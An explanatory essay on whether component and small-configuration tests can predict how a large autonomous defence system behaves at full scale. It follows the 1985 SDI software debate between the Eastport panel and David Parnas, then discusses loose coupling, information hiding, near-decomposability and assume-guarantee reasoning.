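# Can small-scale tests tell us how a large autonomous defence system will behave?

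## Why a large defence system cannot be tested whole

A large autonomous defence system is a set of sensors and weapons whose computers pick targets and fire with little human help, because the fighting moves too fast for people to direct it. The best-known example is a shield against nuclear missiles. Engineers can test the parts of such a system, and often a few parts joined together, but they can rarely test the whole system at full size against a real opponent before a country needs it. In 1985, computer scientists began to argue publicly about whether small tests could substitute for a full-scale one, over an American plan to stop Soviet missiles. The same question now applies to swarms of drones that coordinate in flight, to large groups of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own and pass work to one another), and to Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States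 has been developing since 2025.

### What the Strategic Defense Initiative asked for

The American plan began with a speech by President Ronald Reagan on 23 March 1983. Until then the United States had relied on the threat of retaliation to deter a Soviet attack. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) proposed to destroy the missiles in flight instead, and asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He said the task might not be finished by the end of the century. The speech led to a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars. A new Pentagon office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, was to do enough research for a later president and Congress to decide in the early 1990s whether to build anything.

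A defence has three chances to stop a long-range missile. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the report of a Pentagon advisory panel on computing for SDI, describes them. In the boost phase, which lasts a few minutes, the rocket motor burns so brightly that sensors find it easily, and the missile is a large, fragile target. The missile then releases a "bus", a small vehicle that sends about ten warheads on separate paths, perhaps with decoys among them. In the midcourse phase, the warheads and decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, they re-enter the atmosphere, where air resistance separates the light decoys from the heavy warheads, and the defence may have as little as 40 seconds left.

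Hitting a missile in the boost phase is attractive because one hit destroys everything the missile carries. But the weapons have to be near the launch site at that moment, which means putting them in orbit, where they keep moving relative to the ground. The panel assumed that a weapon in orbit could reach about 2,000 kilometres, so that each satellite covered about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface. If every launch came from one place, only 2.5 per cent of the orbiting force could take part in the boost phase, so the United States would have to build about forty weapons for each one it wanted in range at the right moment. The panel could not say whether the system would need 400 satellites of ten tonnes each or 40,000 of a hundred kilograms, but either way it would be very large.

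### One engagement, step by step

Battle management is the computing and communication that makes this scattered equipment work as a defence by tracking the targets, assigning weapons to them and coordinating the parts. *SDI* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, the agency that advised Congress on technology, works through a hypothetical battle to show what battle management involves.

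A warning satellite detects the hot exhaust of several rising missiles. Its computer opens a track file for each, a running record of the object's positions that it uses to predict where the object will be next. Other satellites see the same missiles from other angles, and the computers have to agree on which sighting belongs to which object. They count the launches and work out which of the satellites carrying interceptors, small rockets that destroy a target by hitting it, are within range. A rule fixed in advance determines when to fire. For instance, if three missiles have gone up within a minute, the computers order interceptors to launch when a fourth goes up. They then assign two particular interceptors to one particular missile.

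The computers must aim each interceptor at where its target will be. An interceptor flying at 8 kilometres a second needs 250 seconds to cover 2,000 kilometres, and a warhead travels 1,750 kilometres in that time. A missile still under power is harder to predict because its path keeps changing, so the computers must keep sending corrections until the interceptor's own sensor takes over. They then judge whether the shot succeeded and, if it did, remove the missile from their list. If the shot failed, one track becomes many as the missile's bus releases its warheads and decoys, and the satellites must pass all of those tracks to the computers handling the next phase. By midcourse, the system might have to distinguish the warheads from hundreds of thousands of decoys.

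People would play little part in operating the system. A commander could put it on alert, and perhaps authorise the first release of weapons or choose among prepared tactics for the last phase. Nobody could approve thousands of interceptors one by one within minutes, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected the system to run almost entirely by itself once on alert.

### Three sizes of test

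Engineers can test such a system at several sizes. A component test covers one part on its own, such as one interceptor fired at one target missile. A small configuration has far fewer parts than the finished system, connected and tested together. For example, engineers installed a test version of Safeguard, the American missile defence of the 1970s, at the Kwajalein missile range in the Pacific, where it faced one or two missiles at a time, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. A full-scale test covers the whole deployed system, under the load and conditions it was designed for. For SDI, that would have meant running every satellite, radar and interceptor together against a mass attack.

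In April 1984, Donald Latham, then the Pentagon's senior official for command and communications, told a symposium that for SDI "a one-on-one test is going to be meaningless", and asked how anyone could stage a test of many against many (*Fast Track For C3I*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1984). The Eastport panel was far more hopeful about the software than its critics were, but it agreed that there could never be a full-scale test short of war.

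The most obvious obstacle is the size of the attack. Adams's 1990 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, describes the attack planners had in mind as thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys, all within about 30 minutes. To rehearse that, the United States would have had to fire a large part of a nuclear arsenal's worth of missiles at itself and use up many of its own interceptors. Other countries would also have been watching. Latham mentioned that the Soviet Union had recently launched a large number of missiles from operational silos in a very short time, and that American warning staff had to work out what they were seeing. Soviet warning staff would have faced the same problem on a much greater scale if the United States had rehearsed the whole battle.

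With enough money and a treaty, it might in principle be possible to test the system against a few hundred unarmed missiles fired at an empty stretch of ocean. But the targets would still be American missiles with American decoys, and no budget can fix that. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), by David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft programs, makes this problem central. It observes that the programs which recognise a target and filter out noise rely on assumptions about how that target behaves. The enemy knows the true behaviour and can change it on the day of battle. The enemy can also jam radio links or destroy satellites, so the designers cannot predict which parts of their own system will be working. The people running a staged attack would have to guess all of this, and they would probably make the same guesses as the designers.

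The shortness of a missile war is a separate problem. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable largely through repair in the field, and he had seen how this happens. Navies fly programmers out to ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A missile shield's first real use would be over in well under an hour if the attack came all at once, and nobody could find a fault, correct it and try again in that time. Many systems enter service without perfect testing and improve through use, but a shield has to be good enough from the start because it may be used in only one battle.

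Even a perfect full-scale test would have had limits. The panel expected the shield to change continually as technology and the Soviet threat changed, so a test would be evidence only about the version tested. It would also cover only one of an immense number of possible battles. The Office of Technology Assessment cites the computer scientist John Shore's calculation that, at one trial a second, it would take about 1.3 billion years to test every case of the program a pocket calculator uses to add two eight-digit numbers. A full-scale test therefore cannot prove that a system works, but it would expose the faults that appear only at full load with all the parts running together, which component tests are least able to show.

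### The centralised model and the panel of 1985

How much a small test can reveal depends on how the parts of the system work together. In 1985, most designs for SDI had parts that worked together very closely. These designs went back to a study, chaired by James Fletcher, that the government commissioned after Reagan's speech. One volume of the Fletcher Report dealt with battle management. To estimate how much computing the job would need, it described an ideal system in which every sensor and weapon has all the information that could be relevant to its task. This ideal system centred on a shared database with a track file for every object in the sky.

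Accounts of this ideal differ. The Eastport Study Group called it a very central architecture. The Office of Technology Assessment read the same volume as describing one battle manager copied onto many satellites, and likened it to designs in which the computers exchange little. The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Copies of one program on many satellites can run without a central computer, but they will reach the same decisions only if they all have the same information about the battle, which has to come from sensors spread around the globe.

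The Fletcher Report warned that its description was not a design manual. It asked how well a satellite could choose targets using only local data, since simpler programs might then be enough. It also warned against designing the sensors and weapons first and adding the software afterwards. Companies produced ten design studies in early 1985, and the panel found that those it reviewed had stayed close to the report's ideal and ignored its warnings. The companies that made presentations to the panel expected battle management to take less than five per cent of the total cost, and had planned everything else before considering it. The panel judged that these designs required excessively sophisticated software and could not be adequately tested. If a satellite chooses its target from a file to which every other satellite contributes, testing that satellite alone shows how it behaves when given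 a file, but not what the file will contain when thousands of objects are moving and some of the contributing satellites have stopped working.

In 1985 the SDI office set up the Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, which became known as the Eastport Study Group. Parnas (1988) recalls in *SDI* that he was invited to join in May 1985 for a fee of $1,000 a day. The panel had ten members, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* (1985), and its chairman was Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California. Its task was to work out what computing and communications the defence would need and to recommend a research programme. It met on 17 days that summer. Parnas resigned on 28 June, convinced that nobody could make the software trustworthy. In December the remaining members reported that a less closely coordinated design would make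 it possible to infer the full system's performance from small tests.

### What the two sides meant by their terms

Parts of a system are loosely coupled if they can act without timely information or instructions from one another. A satellite that picks the nearest missile from its own sensor data, and keeps doing so if it loses radio contact, is loosely coupled to its neighbours. Two satellites that combine their sightings to locate a missile are tightly coupled for that task, because neither can produce the combined track alone. The panel imagined them exchanging measurements about every hundredth of a second. The same two satellites may be loosely coupled for another task.

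Failures are independent when one part's failing does not change the probability that another fails. The Eastport Study Group gave the example of American nuclear missiles. If a missile has been on target in 16 tests out of 20, planners expect about the same proportion of hits in war, because a fault in one missile does not generally cause a fault in the next. Software is the standard counterexample. A worn-out part fails at a more or less random moment and a fresh copy will usually work, but a program with a mistake fails whenever it receives a certain input in a certain state. As the Office of Technology Assessment points out, an identical copy fails in exactly the same way. A hundred satellites running the same program could therefore all go wrong together if they met the same unexpected decoy.

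Much of the dispute depends on the difference between reliability and trustworthiness. Reliability is a measured average, such as the mean time between failures. It is a useful measure for a machine that the owner can repair quickly and whose failures are all tolerable. Trustworthiness is justified confidence that a system will not fail catastrophically when used. The Office of Technology Assessment counted a drop to a tenth of the expected performance as catastrophic, as when a shield meant to stop 10,000 warheads stops 1,000. Following a suggestion by Parnas, it proposed that engineers might express trustworthiness as a limit on the chance that an unacceptable flaw remains after testing, such as less than one in a thousand. It added that nobody had yet published data to support such a measure.

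Suppose one defence system loses an interceptor or two in every exercise, for reasons its engineers understand. A second system has had no failures in exercises with fifty targets, but a bug in its tracking program halts every computer when the five-hundredth track opens. The second system has the better reliability figure, and no exercise with fifty targets would reveal the bug.

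## The argument that testing the parts is enough

The Eastport Study Group named three criteria for judging a proposed shield: performance, cost and testability. Performance meant, roughly, how many warheads the shield would stop in an all-out attack, and testability meant how confidently its owners could determine that performance in advance. The panel knew that nobody would ever stage a full-scale test, so engineers had to arrange the parts in a way that let small tests give an accurate estimate for the whole. It held that an architecture nobody could test was of no value, and it was willing to spend more on weapons to get a testable one.

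### A shield organised like an army

In September 1985 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum wrote that a Star Wars defence would have to respond to an attack "as a single organism", coordinating perhaps millions of actions on a schedule timed in milliseconds. The panel quoted this sentence to disagree with it. A commander-in-chief cannot direct every soldier and does not need to, because officers delegate tasks to subordinates, who delegate parts of them in turn.

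The panel wanted the satellites to work in the same way. The lowest level would consist of battle groups, each with several sensor and weapon satellites within a few hundred kilometres of one another. The satellites in a group would pool their measurements of the missiles below them and send a short summary to the next level, where computers would combine the summaries from many groups into a picture of the whole attack. Orders would travel down the levels, starting as general instructions and becoming more detailed at each one. Satellites in different orbits drift apart, so the membership of each group would keep changing.

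This arrangement works only if a group can do without distant information for a while. The panel argued that it can, because the time available for coordination grows with distance. A warhead travelling at 7 kilometres a second takes nearly five minutes to cross 2,000 kilometres, the reach that the panel assumed for a weapon in orbit. A radio signal crosses the same distance in less than a hundredth of a second. Events far beyond a satellite's reach do not immediately affect what it should shoot at, so news of them can arrive a little late without doing harm. The panel expected computers to update the picture of the whole attack no more than about once a second, because it draws on information from such a large area. The panel also favoured designs in which a satellite uses coordinating information when it is available and otherwise relies on its own sensors.

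If the groups can act alone, engineers can "test each independent platform or group separately", the panel wrote. If each one works, "its independence allows one to infer that the whole will work also".

### The missile force as a model

The United States already relied on an inference of this kind. Nobody had ever fired the whole American nuclear arsenal, yet planners were confident that most of it would work. The panel gave two reasons for this confidence. First, the missiles were independent of one another, so planners could scale up a test score of 16 hits in 20 to about 800 hits from a force of 1,000. The panel called the missiles' effects additive, meaning that the effect of the force is the sum of what its members do. Second, the arsenal was diverse. The United States had bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines, known together as the triad, so if the Soviet Union found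 a way to stop one of them, the other two would still be a threat.

The panel did not expect a shield to involve more hardware than one arm of the triad, so the amount of equipment could not explain why a shield should be harder to trust. It concluded that the difference lay in coordination. A missile does not depend on other missiles after launch, whereas the designs companies had drawn up for SDI depended on constant exchanges between satellites. If designers removed most of those exchanges, the shield would resemble the missile force, and engineers could test it in the same way.

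If satellites choose targets without consulting one another, two may fire at the same missile while another missile gets away. The panel studied this with a preliminary analysis and simulations of the boost phase, in which each weapon satellite chose its targets from its own sensor data. The defence needed only about 20 per cent more shots than a perfectly coordinated one to destroy the same number of missiles. That figure must depend on how the satellites choose targets and how soon they detect that another satellite has hit one.

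Doing without coordination would take 20 per cent more shots, which is a lot of hardware. Suppose a perfectly coordinated defence needed 1,000 shots in the boost phase. If all the launches came from one place, the United States would have to keep forty times as many, or 40,000, in orbit, and 48,000 without coordination. The panel still thought the extra hardware worthwhile. Software would make up no more than a few per cent of the total cost, even by the highest estimates, so designers are tempted to save on weapons by writing cleverer programs. The panel warned that this could produce a cheaper system "that simply does not work".

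### The panel's exceptions

The panel accepted that some parts could not work alone. Commanders had to keep tight central control. Two sensors that locate a missile by viewing it from different angles also have to coordinate tightly, though only over a small area. Neither exception weakens the argument much, since engineers can test a pair of sensors or a whole battle group as one unit.

The midcourse phase fits this argument less well. While the warheads coast through space, the defence can predict where each will land and shoot first at those heading for places where too many would arrive together. Without this, the last layer of the defence might face more warheads at one city than it could handle while interceptors elsewhere went unused. The panel thought this coordination could substantially reduce the number of warheads that got through. But it depends on information about the whole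 attack, and the panel conceded that the software would be difficult to test directly and that engineers would have to rely on simulations.

The exception covers a large part of the battle. In the panel's own simulations, 30 to 40 per cent of the orbiting weapons could take part in midcourse, but only about 10 per cent could do so in the boost phase, even when launches were spread over an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres. The argument from independent parts is therefore strongest in the phase when the fewest orbiting weapons can fire.

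The panel also warned that operating systems, the programs that share out a computer's memory and processing time among other programs, may appear to work perfectly under a light load and then fail under a heavier one. The heavier load can produce combinations of delays and faults that the programmers did not foresee. The panel offered this as a reason to avoid complex coordination between satellites, but a battle group that coordinates with no other group can fail in the same way. If the Soviet Union launched its whole attack from one region, the groups overhead would have to deal with all of it at once. A realistic test of one group therefore needs an attack close to full size, even though it needs only a few satellites.

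The panel proposed in-line testing, in which engineers feed simulated data to real satellites, first on the ground and later in orbit. Testers can simulate as many missiles as they like, but the simulated missiles will behave only as the programmers expect.

### Five premises

The panel did not set out its premises one by one. Written out in full, the argument needs five:

1. The system divides into parts with known interfaces, meaning that engineers know everything that passes between a part and the rest of the system.
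2. The parts affect one another only through those interfaces.
3. The parts fail independently.
4. Behaviour does not change with number, whether of parts or of targets.
5. The tests resemble use.

Suppose engineers test one battle group of five satellites to predict how two hundred such groups will perform in a war. They have to isolate the group and supply whatever it would normally receive from outside. They can do this only if they know what those inputs are, and under premise 1 they do. They then assume that the group will behave among its neighbours as it did alone. Premise 2 justifies this assumption, but it would be false if, for example, one group's radio transmissions drowned out another's.

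Next the engineers multiply the result by two hundred and expect the real total to be close to that figure. They need premise 3 for this, because if failures tended to come together, the average might be unchanged but the shield could do far better or far worse on the day. Premise 4 allows them to assume that the two-hundredth group will add as much as the first, and that a group which coped with fifty missiles will cope with a thousand. They need premise 5 to apply these conclusions from exercises to a war.

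The panel's wording conflates premises 2 and 3. It wrote that one missile's malfunctioning does not generally cause another's, which is a claim about whether missiles influence one another. But inferring 800 hits in 1,000 from 16 hits in 20 requires a claim about probabilities. Parts can fail together without influencing one another, as satellites running the same program would if they met the same unexpected decoy. The panel also wrote that an error in one part of a decentralised system affects only that part. This is true of one of its examples, a satellite that loses its data to radiation from a nearby nuclear explosion, but not of a programming error shared by a hundred identical satellites.

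The panel's answer to shared errors was again diversity. If several companies built the satellites, each with its own hardware and programs, an error or weakness in one design would be unlikely to recur in the others. So loose coupling alone does not establish premise 3, because the case for it also depends on who builds the parts. Diversity also makes testing harder. With five designs instead of one, engineers have to test five kinds of satellite and the ten pairings of different designs that might have to work together in a battle group.

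The comparison with missiles supports premise 5 the least. A missile has to reach a fixed point on the map, such as a city, which won't move in a war, but a shield has to hit objects the enemy has designed, among decoys the enemy has chosen. The panel expected a loosely coupled shield to survive an attack on its satellites better than a centralised one. But when it discussed strategy, it cited how far designers should consider attacks on the defence system itself as an example of a question beyond its expertise.

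### Parnas's case

Parnas sent the SDI office eight short essays with his letter of resignation in June 1985. They are relevant to nearly every premise of the panel's report, though they are not a reply to its final text, because the panel did not report until December.

Parnas starts by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. Engineers can describe many physical systems by continuous functions, in which a small change in the input always produces a small change in the output. If a beam bends by two millimetres under nine tonnes and slightly more under eleven, engineers can expect it to bend by an amount in between under ten. But a program moves among an enormous number of separate states, and it can handle 499 targets and 501 targets correctly and still crash at 500. Testers can therefore infer much less from one test about how the program will handle similar inputs.

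Parnas described a case in which testing small parts is enough. Like software, a computer's circuits have an enormous number of states, but manufacturers build them from many copies of very small subsystems. Because of this repetition, they can test each subsystem exhaustively and don't need to test the whole that way. Parnas noted that designers do sometimes make mistakes in computer hardware, but usually in the parts that don't repeat. Software seldom has this repetitive structure, because there is seldom a good reason to write it that way.

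The panel's shield would be somewhat like a repetitive circuit, since it would consist of many similar battle groups doing similar work, but each group would be far too big to test exhaustively. A manufacturer can check a small subsystem of a circuit in every possible state, but no tester could do that for the long programs a battle group would run for tracking, aiming and telling warheads from decoys. If the testers missed an error in one group, every copy would contain it.

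Parnas agreed that dividing software into modules "clearly helps", because each module then handles few enough cases for engineers to analyse it completely. But he thought that surprises would still occur, because the human mind cannot fully grasp the many conditions that arise when modules interact. In his experience, software was harder to build when it had more interfaces and more parts that different people could modify separately, and harder still when the interfaces changed. He expected SDI's sensors and weapons to go on changing for many years after deployment. The panel wanted them to change, and recommended an "open system" into which engineers could quickly insert new components, built around a fixed core of rules for exchanging information. Premise 1 would be fairly safe if that core stayed fixed, but Parnas's experience suggested that it would not.

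The essays come closest to the panel's proposal in a short passage on "fail-soft" software, which loses some of its performance when a part fails but goes on working. A loosely coupled shield is supposed to fail in just this way. Parnas wrote that he had seen no success with such software except where four conditions held:

- (a) Past history allows engineers to predict the likely failures.
- (b) Component failures are unlikely and statistically independent.
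- (c) The system has excess capacity.
- (d) Any real-time deadlines are soft, so that the system can miss one without long-term effects.

Parnas said that none of the four was true of the battle-management software SDI required. The panel's design comes closer to meeting some of them. It provides excess capacity, because the panel was willing to buy extra weapons and wanted computers with speed to spare. But an attacker can use up that capacity by sending more missiles and decoys, and Parnas doubted that designers could predict even the worst case with any confidence. The deadlines are also a little softer than he allowed. If a satellite fires too late in the boost phase, a missile can release about ten warheads, which is a serious loss, but the later layers still have a chance to stop them. The panel was relying on diversity to make failures independent. Its design does nothing to meet condition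 (a), because a shield that has never been attacked has no history of failures under attack.

In December 1985 Parnas warned Congress that the SDI software would be open to catastrophic failure (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). According to Adams, Parnas told a Senate subcommittee that engineers could build reliable software if they knew all the requirements and the software was controllable and predictable. He said the telephone system met those conditions but SDI did not, because Soviet strategy and tactics would determine what the software had to do. He also said that redundancy, meaning spare parts that take over when others fail, protects a system against independent failures of its components but much less against design mistakes.

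Parnas (1986) argued more simply, in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, that nobody would ever trust the software because nobody could verify its correctness by actual use. This rejects the panel's inference altogether, since no number of component tests adds up to actual use. Taken literally, it would also seem to rule out trust in the missile force, which has never fought a nuclear war. The obvious defence of Parnas is that a test flight is close to actual use of a missile, while an exercise against American targets with American decoys is much further from actual use of a shield. His objection therefore depends mainly on premise 5.

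### The replies

The SDI office answered Parnas as soon as his resignation became public. Parnas had addressed his letter to Commander Offutt, the office's deputy director for battle management. The New York Times (1985) quoted Offutt as saying that the goal was a "realistic testing program", which he was convinced computer simulation of possible events could provide. This comes close to conceding that a realistic physical test was not feasible. It also makes the shield's credibility depend on whether the people writing the simulation have thought of the right events.

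John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence, objected that Parnas was claiming more than computer science could support. His draft *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985) disputes the claim by Parnas and the campaigning group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility that nobody could debug the computer part of SDI. He expressed no opinion on the sensors or the weapons. In *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (McCarthy, 1985), written for an online forum about the dangers of computing, he recalls telling a press conference that no principle of computer science prevents people from writing and debugging a program for any particular task.

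McCarthy was right that there is no such principle, but Parnas did not rely on one in his essays. He concluded that people could never have any confidence that they had succeeded, which could be true even if the program were perfect. A mathematical proof that the program was correct would not settle the matter, because it would show only that the program does what its written specification requires. If the specification describes the wrong decoys, the shield can fail even though the proof is sound.

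Adams also quotes Frederick Brooks, who wrote *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on managing large software projects, as seeing no reason why engineers could not build the software SDI required with existing technology. Brooks also asked, "How good is good enough?" Parnas answered in a letter to the magazine *Computer* that a system is good enough only if its owners are very sure of its quality and know that it will not fail catastrophically. Parnas was addressing what anyone could know about the system once it was built, rather than whether engineers could build it.

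The same thing happened in a public debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1985. Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that SDI's software was not feasible, while the panel's chairman, Danny Cohen, and another member, Charles Seitz, argued that it was. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, describes a university course built around recordings of the debate and reduces each main speech to premises and a conclusion. In this summary, Seitz argues that engineers understand hierarchical control well, that it suits both the flow of information and the physical layout of the satellites, and that it leads naturally to modules, which make a reliable system easier to build. Bowyer summarises the exchange as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it", and judges that Seitz did not refute Parnas's technical argument.

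That verdict is fair to the speech as Bowyer summarises it, but the panel's written report makes a stronger case. It requires any acceptable design to be testable and explains specifically how small tests could meet that requirement. However, it gives little support to premises 3 and 5, which Parnas was attacking.

In the debate, Cohen cited the space shuttle as a system that needed large and complex software. Parnas replied that NASA can delay a launch up to the last second, whereas a president cannot telephone Moscow to delay a nuclear war. Bowyer extends the point with a table comparing SDI with a chess program, telephone switching, the shuttle, a nuclear power plant and a fighter jet. The table lists six properties that make a system hard to design and test, including an intelligent adversary, starting conditions that the adversary controls and the need for coordinated computing across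 many machines. Only SDI has all six, although a loosely coupled design would need less coordination between machines.

The argument reached the journal *Science* in July 1986, with a letter from Parnas and a response from the panel's side, both under the heading *Star Wars Software*. In the response, Cohen and Seitz (1986) replied to both Parnas and Herbert Lin, who had written about the weaknesses of SDI's software. They complained that each critic was pursuing "his own crusade" and not responding to the Eastport report. Lin had asked whether deterrence was the primary goal. They answered that the word "deterrence" appeared only three times in the report, once in a quotation from the White House and twice in remarks about American offensive forces. They said the panel had discussed technical and management questions and had no mandate to propose national policy.

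### Near-perfect defence or deterrence

The two sides agreed on more facts than this tone suggests. Both accepted that a full-scale test was impossible and that any program of this size would contain errors. The panel's report thanked Parnas among the experts who had helped it. On the facts, they disagreed about whether designers could reduce coordination between the parts enough for them to work and fail independently, and about whether partial tests and simulations could stand in for battle.

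They also defined success differently. Parnas held SDI to the goal Reagan had announced. In *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI"), Parnas (1987) recalls being told that SDI was a way out of the arms race and would end the fear of nuclear weapons. By that standard, a shield has to work almost perfectly the first time, and its owners have to know in advance that it will. Adams points out that a defence that is 99.9 per cent effective would still let through ten of 10,000 attacking nuclear missiles. Parnas argued in 1986 that the United States could not abandon deterrence if it could not trust the shield, and he later called SDI "a violation of professional responsibility" in the title of an essay.

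The panel did not expect the early deployments of the 1990s to be "near-perfect", but thought they would be useful if they stopped enough warheads to make Soviet planners less certain of how an attack would turn out. A shield built between 2000 and 2010 might be effective enough that no Soviet planner could feel reasonably assured of success. Adams reports that Cohen regarded any progress towards missile defence as a major accomplishment. The purpose the report gave for a shield was therefore largely deterrence, although Cohen and Seitz were right that it scarcely used the word.

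These two aims call for different evidence. Deterrence depends mostly on what the attacker believes. A Soviet planner who thought the shield had an even chance of working could not count on a successful first strike, and the Americans would not need to know whether it worked either. Bowyer cites a similar argument from 2001 by Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, that even a missile defence that does not work properly would make an adversary think twice. A rough estimate from small tests is enough for a country that keeps its nuclear missiles, but a country that plans to give them up and depend on the shield could not accept an even chance.

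The panel's argument does not fully hold even under the lower standard, because the panel itself had asked for a design whose full performance engineers could infer accurately from small tests. Deterrence by uncertainty could also fail if Soviet engineers discovered a decoy that fooled the program running on every satellite. Soviet planners would then have little uncertainty left, and the Americans might not know that anything had changed.

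## What loosely coupled parts still share

The panel expected engineers to test one battle group alone and trust it to behave the same way among its neighbours. This works only if the engineers know everything the group would receive from the rest of the shield (premise 1) and nothing else can affect it (premise 2). The panel supported both premises mainly by arguing that the groups would exchange few messages. But satellites that never exchange a message can still jam each other's radios, waste shots on the same missile or crash at the same moment.

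### Where to divide a system

Modular decomposition means dividing a system into parts with stated interfaces, so that people can build and check each part separately. Thirteen years before he left the panel, Parnas published some of the best-known advice on where to divide a system. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a small program that makes an index. The program takes lines of text, rotates each one so that every word comes first in turn, and sorts the rotated lines alphabetically.

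Most programmers would write separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing the lines. Nearly all of these modules then depend on how the computer stores the lines, so changing the storage format can mean changing every one of them. In Parnas's alternative, a single module stores the lines, and the others can access them only through requests, such as one for the third character of the second word of line ten. A new format then affects only that module. Parnas called this principle information hiding. Each module hides one design decision from the others, and its interface reveals as little as possible about how it works.

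A satellite designed this way would report where a missile is and how uncertain the estimate is, but nothing about how its sensor works. Engineers could later install a better sensor without changing any other satellite, which is what the panel wanted from its "open system".

Parnas also observed that the two index programs could be identical once assembled. He treats a module as a work assignment. Good modules let a programmer understand or change one part without studying the rest, but they do not keep the parts separate while the program runs. Two modules with clean interfaces may still compete for the same memory or processor time. Information hiding therefore helps with premise 1 but does little for premise 2.

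Herbert Simon (1962), an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, approached the matter from the other side in *The Architecture of Complexity*, by asking how strongly the parts of a system act on one another. Simon imagined a perfectly insulated building. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. This rate is large within a room, and between rooms it never exceeds some small number ε. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable and stated two results:

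- In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others.
- In the long run, each room depends on the others only in an aggregate way, through their average temperatures and not through the temperature of any particular cubicle.

Suppose the temperature difference between two cubicles in one room halves every hour, while the difference between two rooms halves every hundred hours. After ten hours, the cubicles have about a thousandth of their original difference left, but the rooms still have 93 per cent of theirs.

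The panel's principle that distant events leave more time for coordination is close to Simon's idea, with battle groups in place of rooms. It works well for the boost phase, which lasts only a few minutes. In the much longer midcourse phase, a warhead coasting for 20 to 30 minutes at 7 kilometres a second travels 8,400 to 12,600 kilometres. That is four to six times the reach of an orbiting weapon, so another battle group has to deal with whatever the first one misses.

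Simon's own qualifications also apply to a shield. Simon noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and very specific interactions over great distances. A radio link between satellites does the same. Simon also had to make an exception for consumers when treating an economy as nearly decomposable, because they have strong links to most industries. A shield's central command is in a similar position. The results also concern systems like the building, in which a weak link always has a weak effect. In software, a weak link can have a strong effect, since one malformed message can halt a computer that has handled a million good ones.

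### Three meanings of loose coupling

People who call a system loosely coupled may mean that its parts exchange few messages, share no state, or can tolerate delays. A system can be loosely coupled in one of these ways and tightly coupled in another.

The Eastport Study Group mostly took loose coupling to mean that parts exchange few messages, but it also argued that a missile shield needs little shared state, meaning a common record that every part must keep consistent. It contrasted the shield with a bank, whose computers must agree on every transaction because losing even the smallest one makes the accounts wrong. A satellite that loses track of a missile can start a new track from fresh sensor data.

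The sociologist Charles Perrow popularised the use of "loose coupling" to mean slack in time in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to Perrow's summary of the theory in *Accidents, Normal*, a tightly coupled system has steps that nobody can delay or reorder, only one way to reach the goal, and few spare supplies or staff. Perrow distinguished coupling from complexity, the tendency of parts to interact in ways that nobody planned. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

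By Perrow's standard, a satellite that attacks missiles during their boost phase is tightly coupled to its task even if it never exchanges a message. It has a few minutes and one way to do the job, and if it fails, its neighbours may not have time to take over. Only the later layers of the shield provide some slack.

Air traffic control is nearly the reverse. Its controllers exchange messages all day, but its designers built in plenty of slack. They divided the sky into sectors, limited what happens when one controller hands an aircraft to another, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes in time. Some researchers had cited air traffic control as evidence that complex, tightly coupled systems can run with very few accidents. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply that it is safe because its designers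 kept it loosely coupled, which seems to support Perrow. But they think Perrow is too pessimistic when he concludes that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable and that the most dangerous of these systems should not exist. They argue that engineers can often make such a system simpler and more loosely coupled if they accept losing some efficiency.

That supports the panel's general approach. But air traffic controllers get much of their slack by delaying aircraft, and a defence system cannot delay incoming warheads. Perrow, who listed missile defences in space among the newer risky systems, also described a dilemma that the panel's design does not escape. Tight coupling requires central decisions because only the top level can see the whole system, but unexpected interactions require local decisions because only people close to the trouble can understand it. The panel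 wanted central control over the release of weapons and local control over almost everything else. That may be the best available compromise, but it leaves nobody able to notice an unexpected interaction between two groups and correct it within minutes.

### Proving that parts fit together

Dulac and colleagues also point out that accidents can happen when every component is working, because the components interact unsafely. Each part would pass its own test. To rule out such accidents, engineers have to check what each part assumes about the others.

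Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method of doing so. Computer scientists, among them Cliff Jones, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy, developed it from the early 1980s to prove things about programs that run side by side. The expression ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that part M keeps the guarantee G in any surroundings that satisfy the assumption A. If A is simply "true", M needs nothing from its surroundings. Writing M₁ ∥ M₂ for two parts running together, the basic rule is:

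If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩.

If one part behaves well whenever its assumption holds, and the other part always makes that assumption true, the two together behave well.

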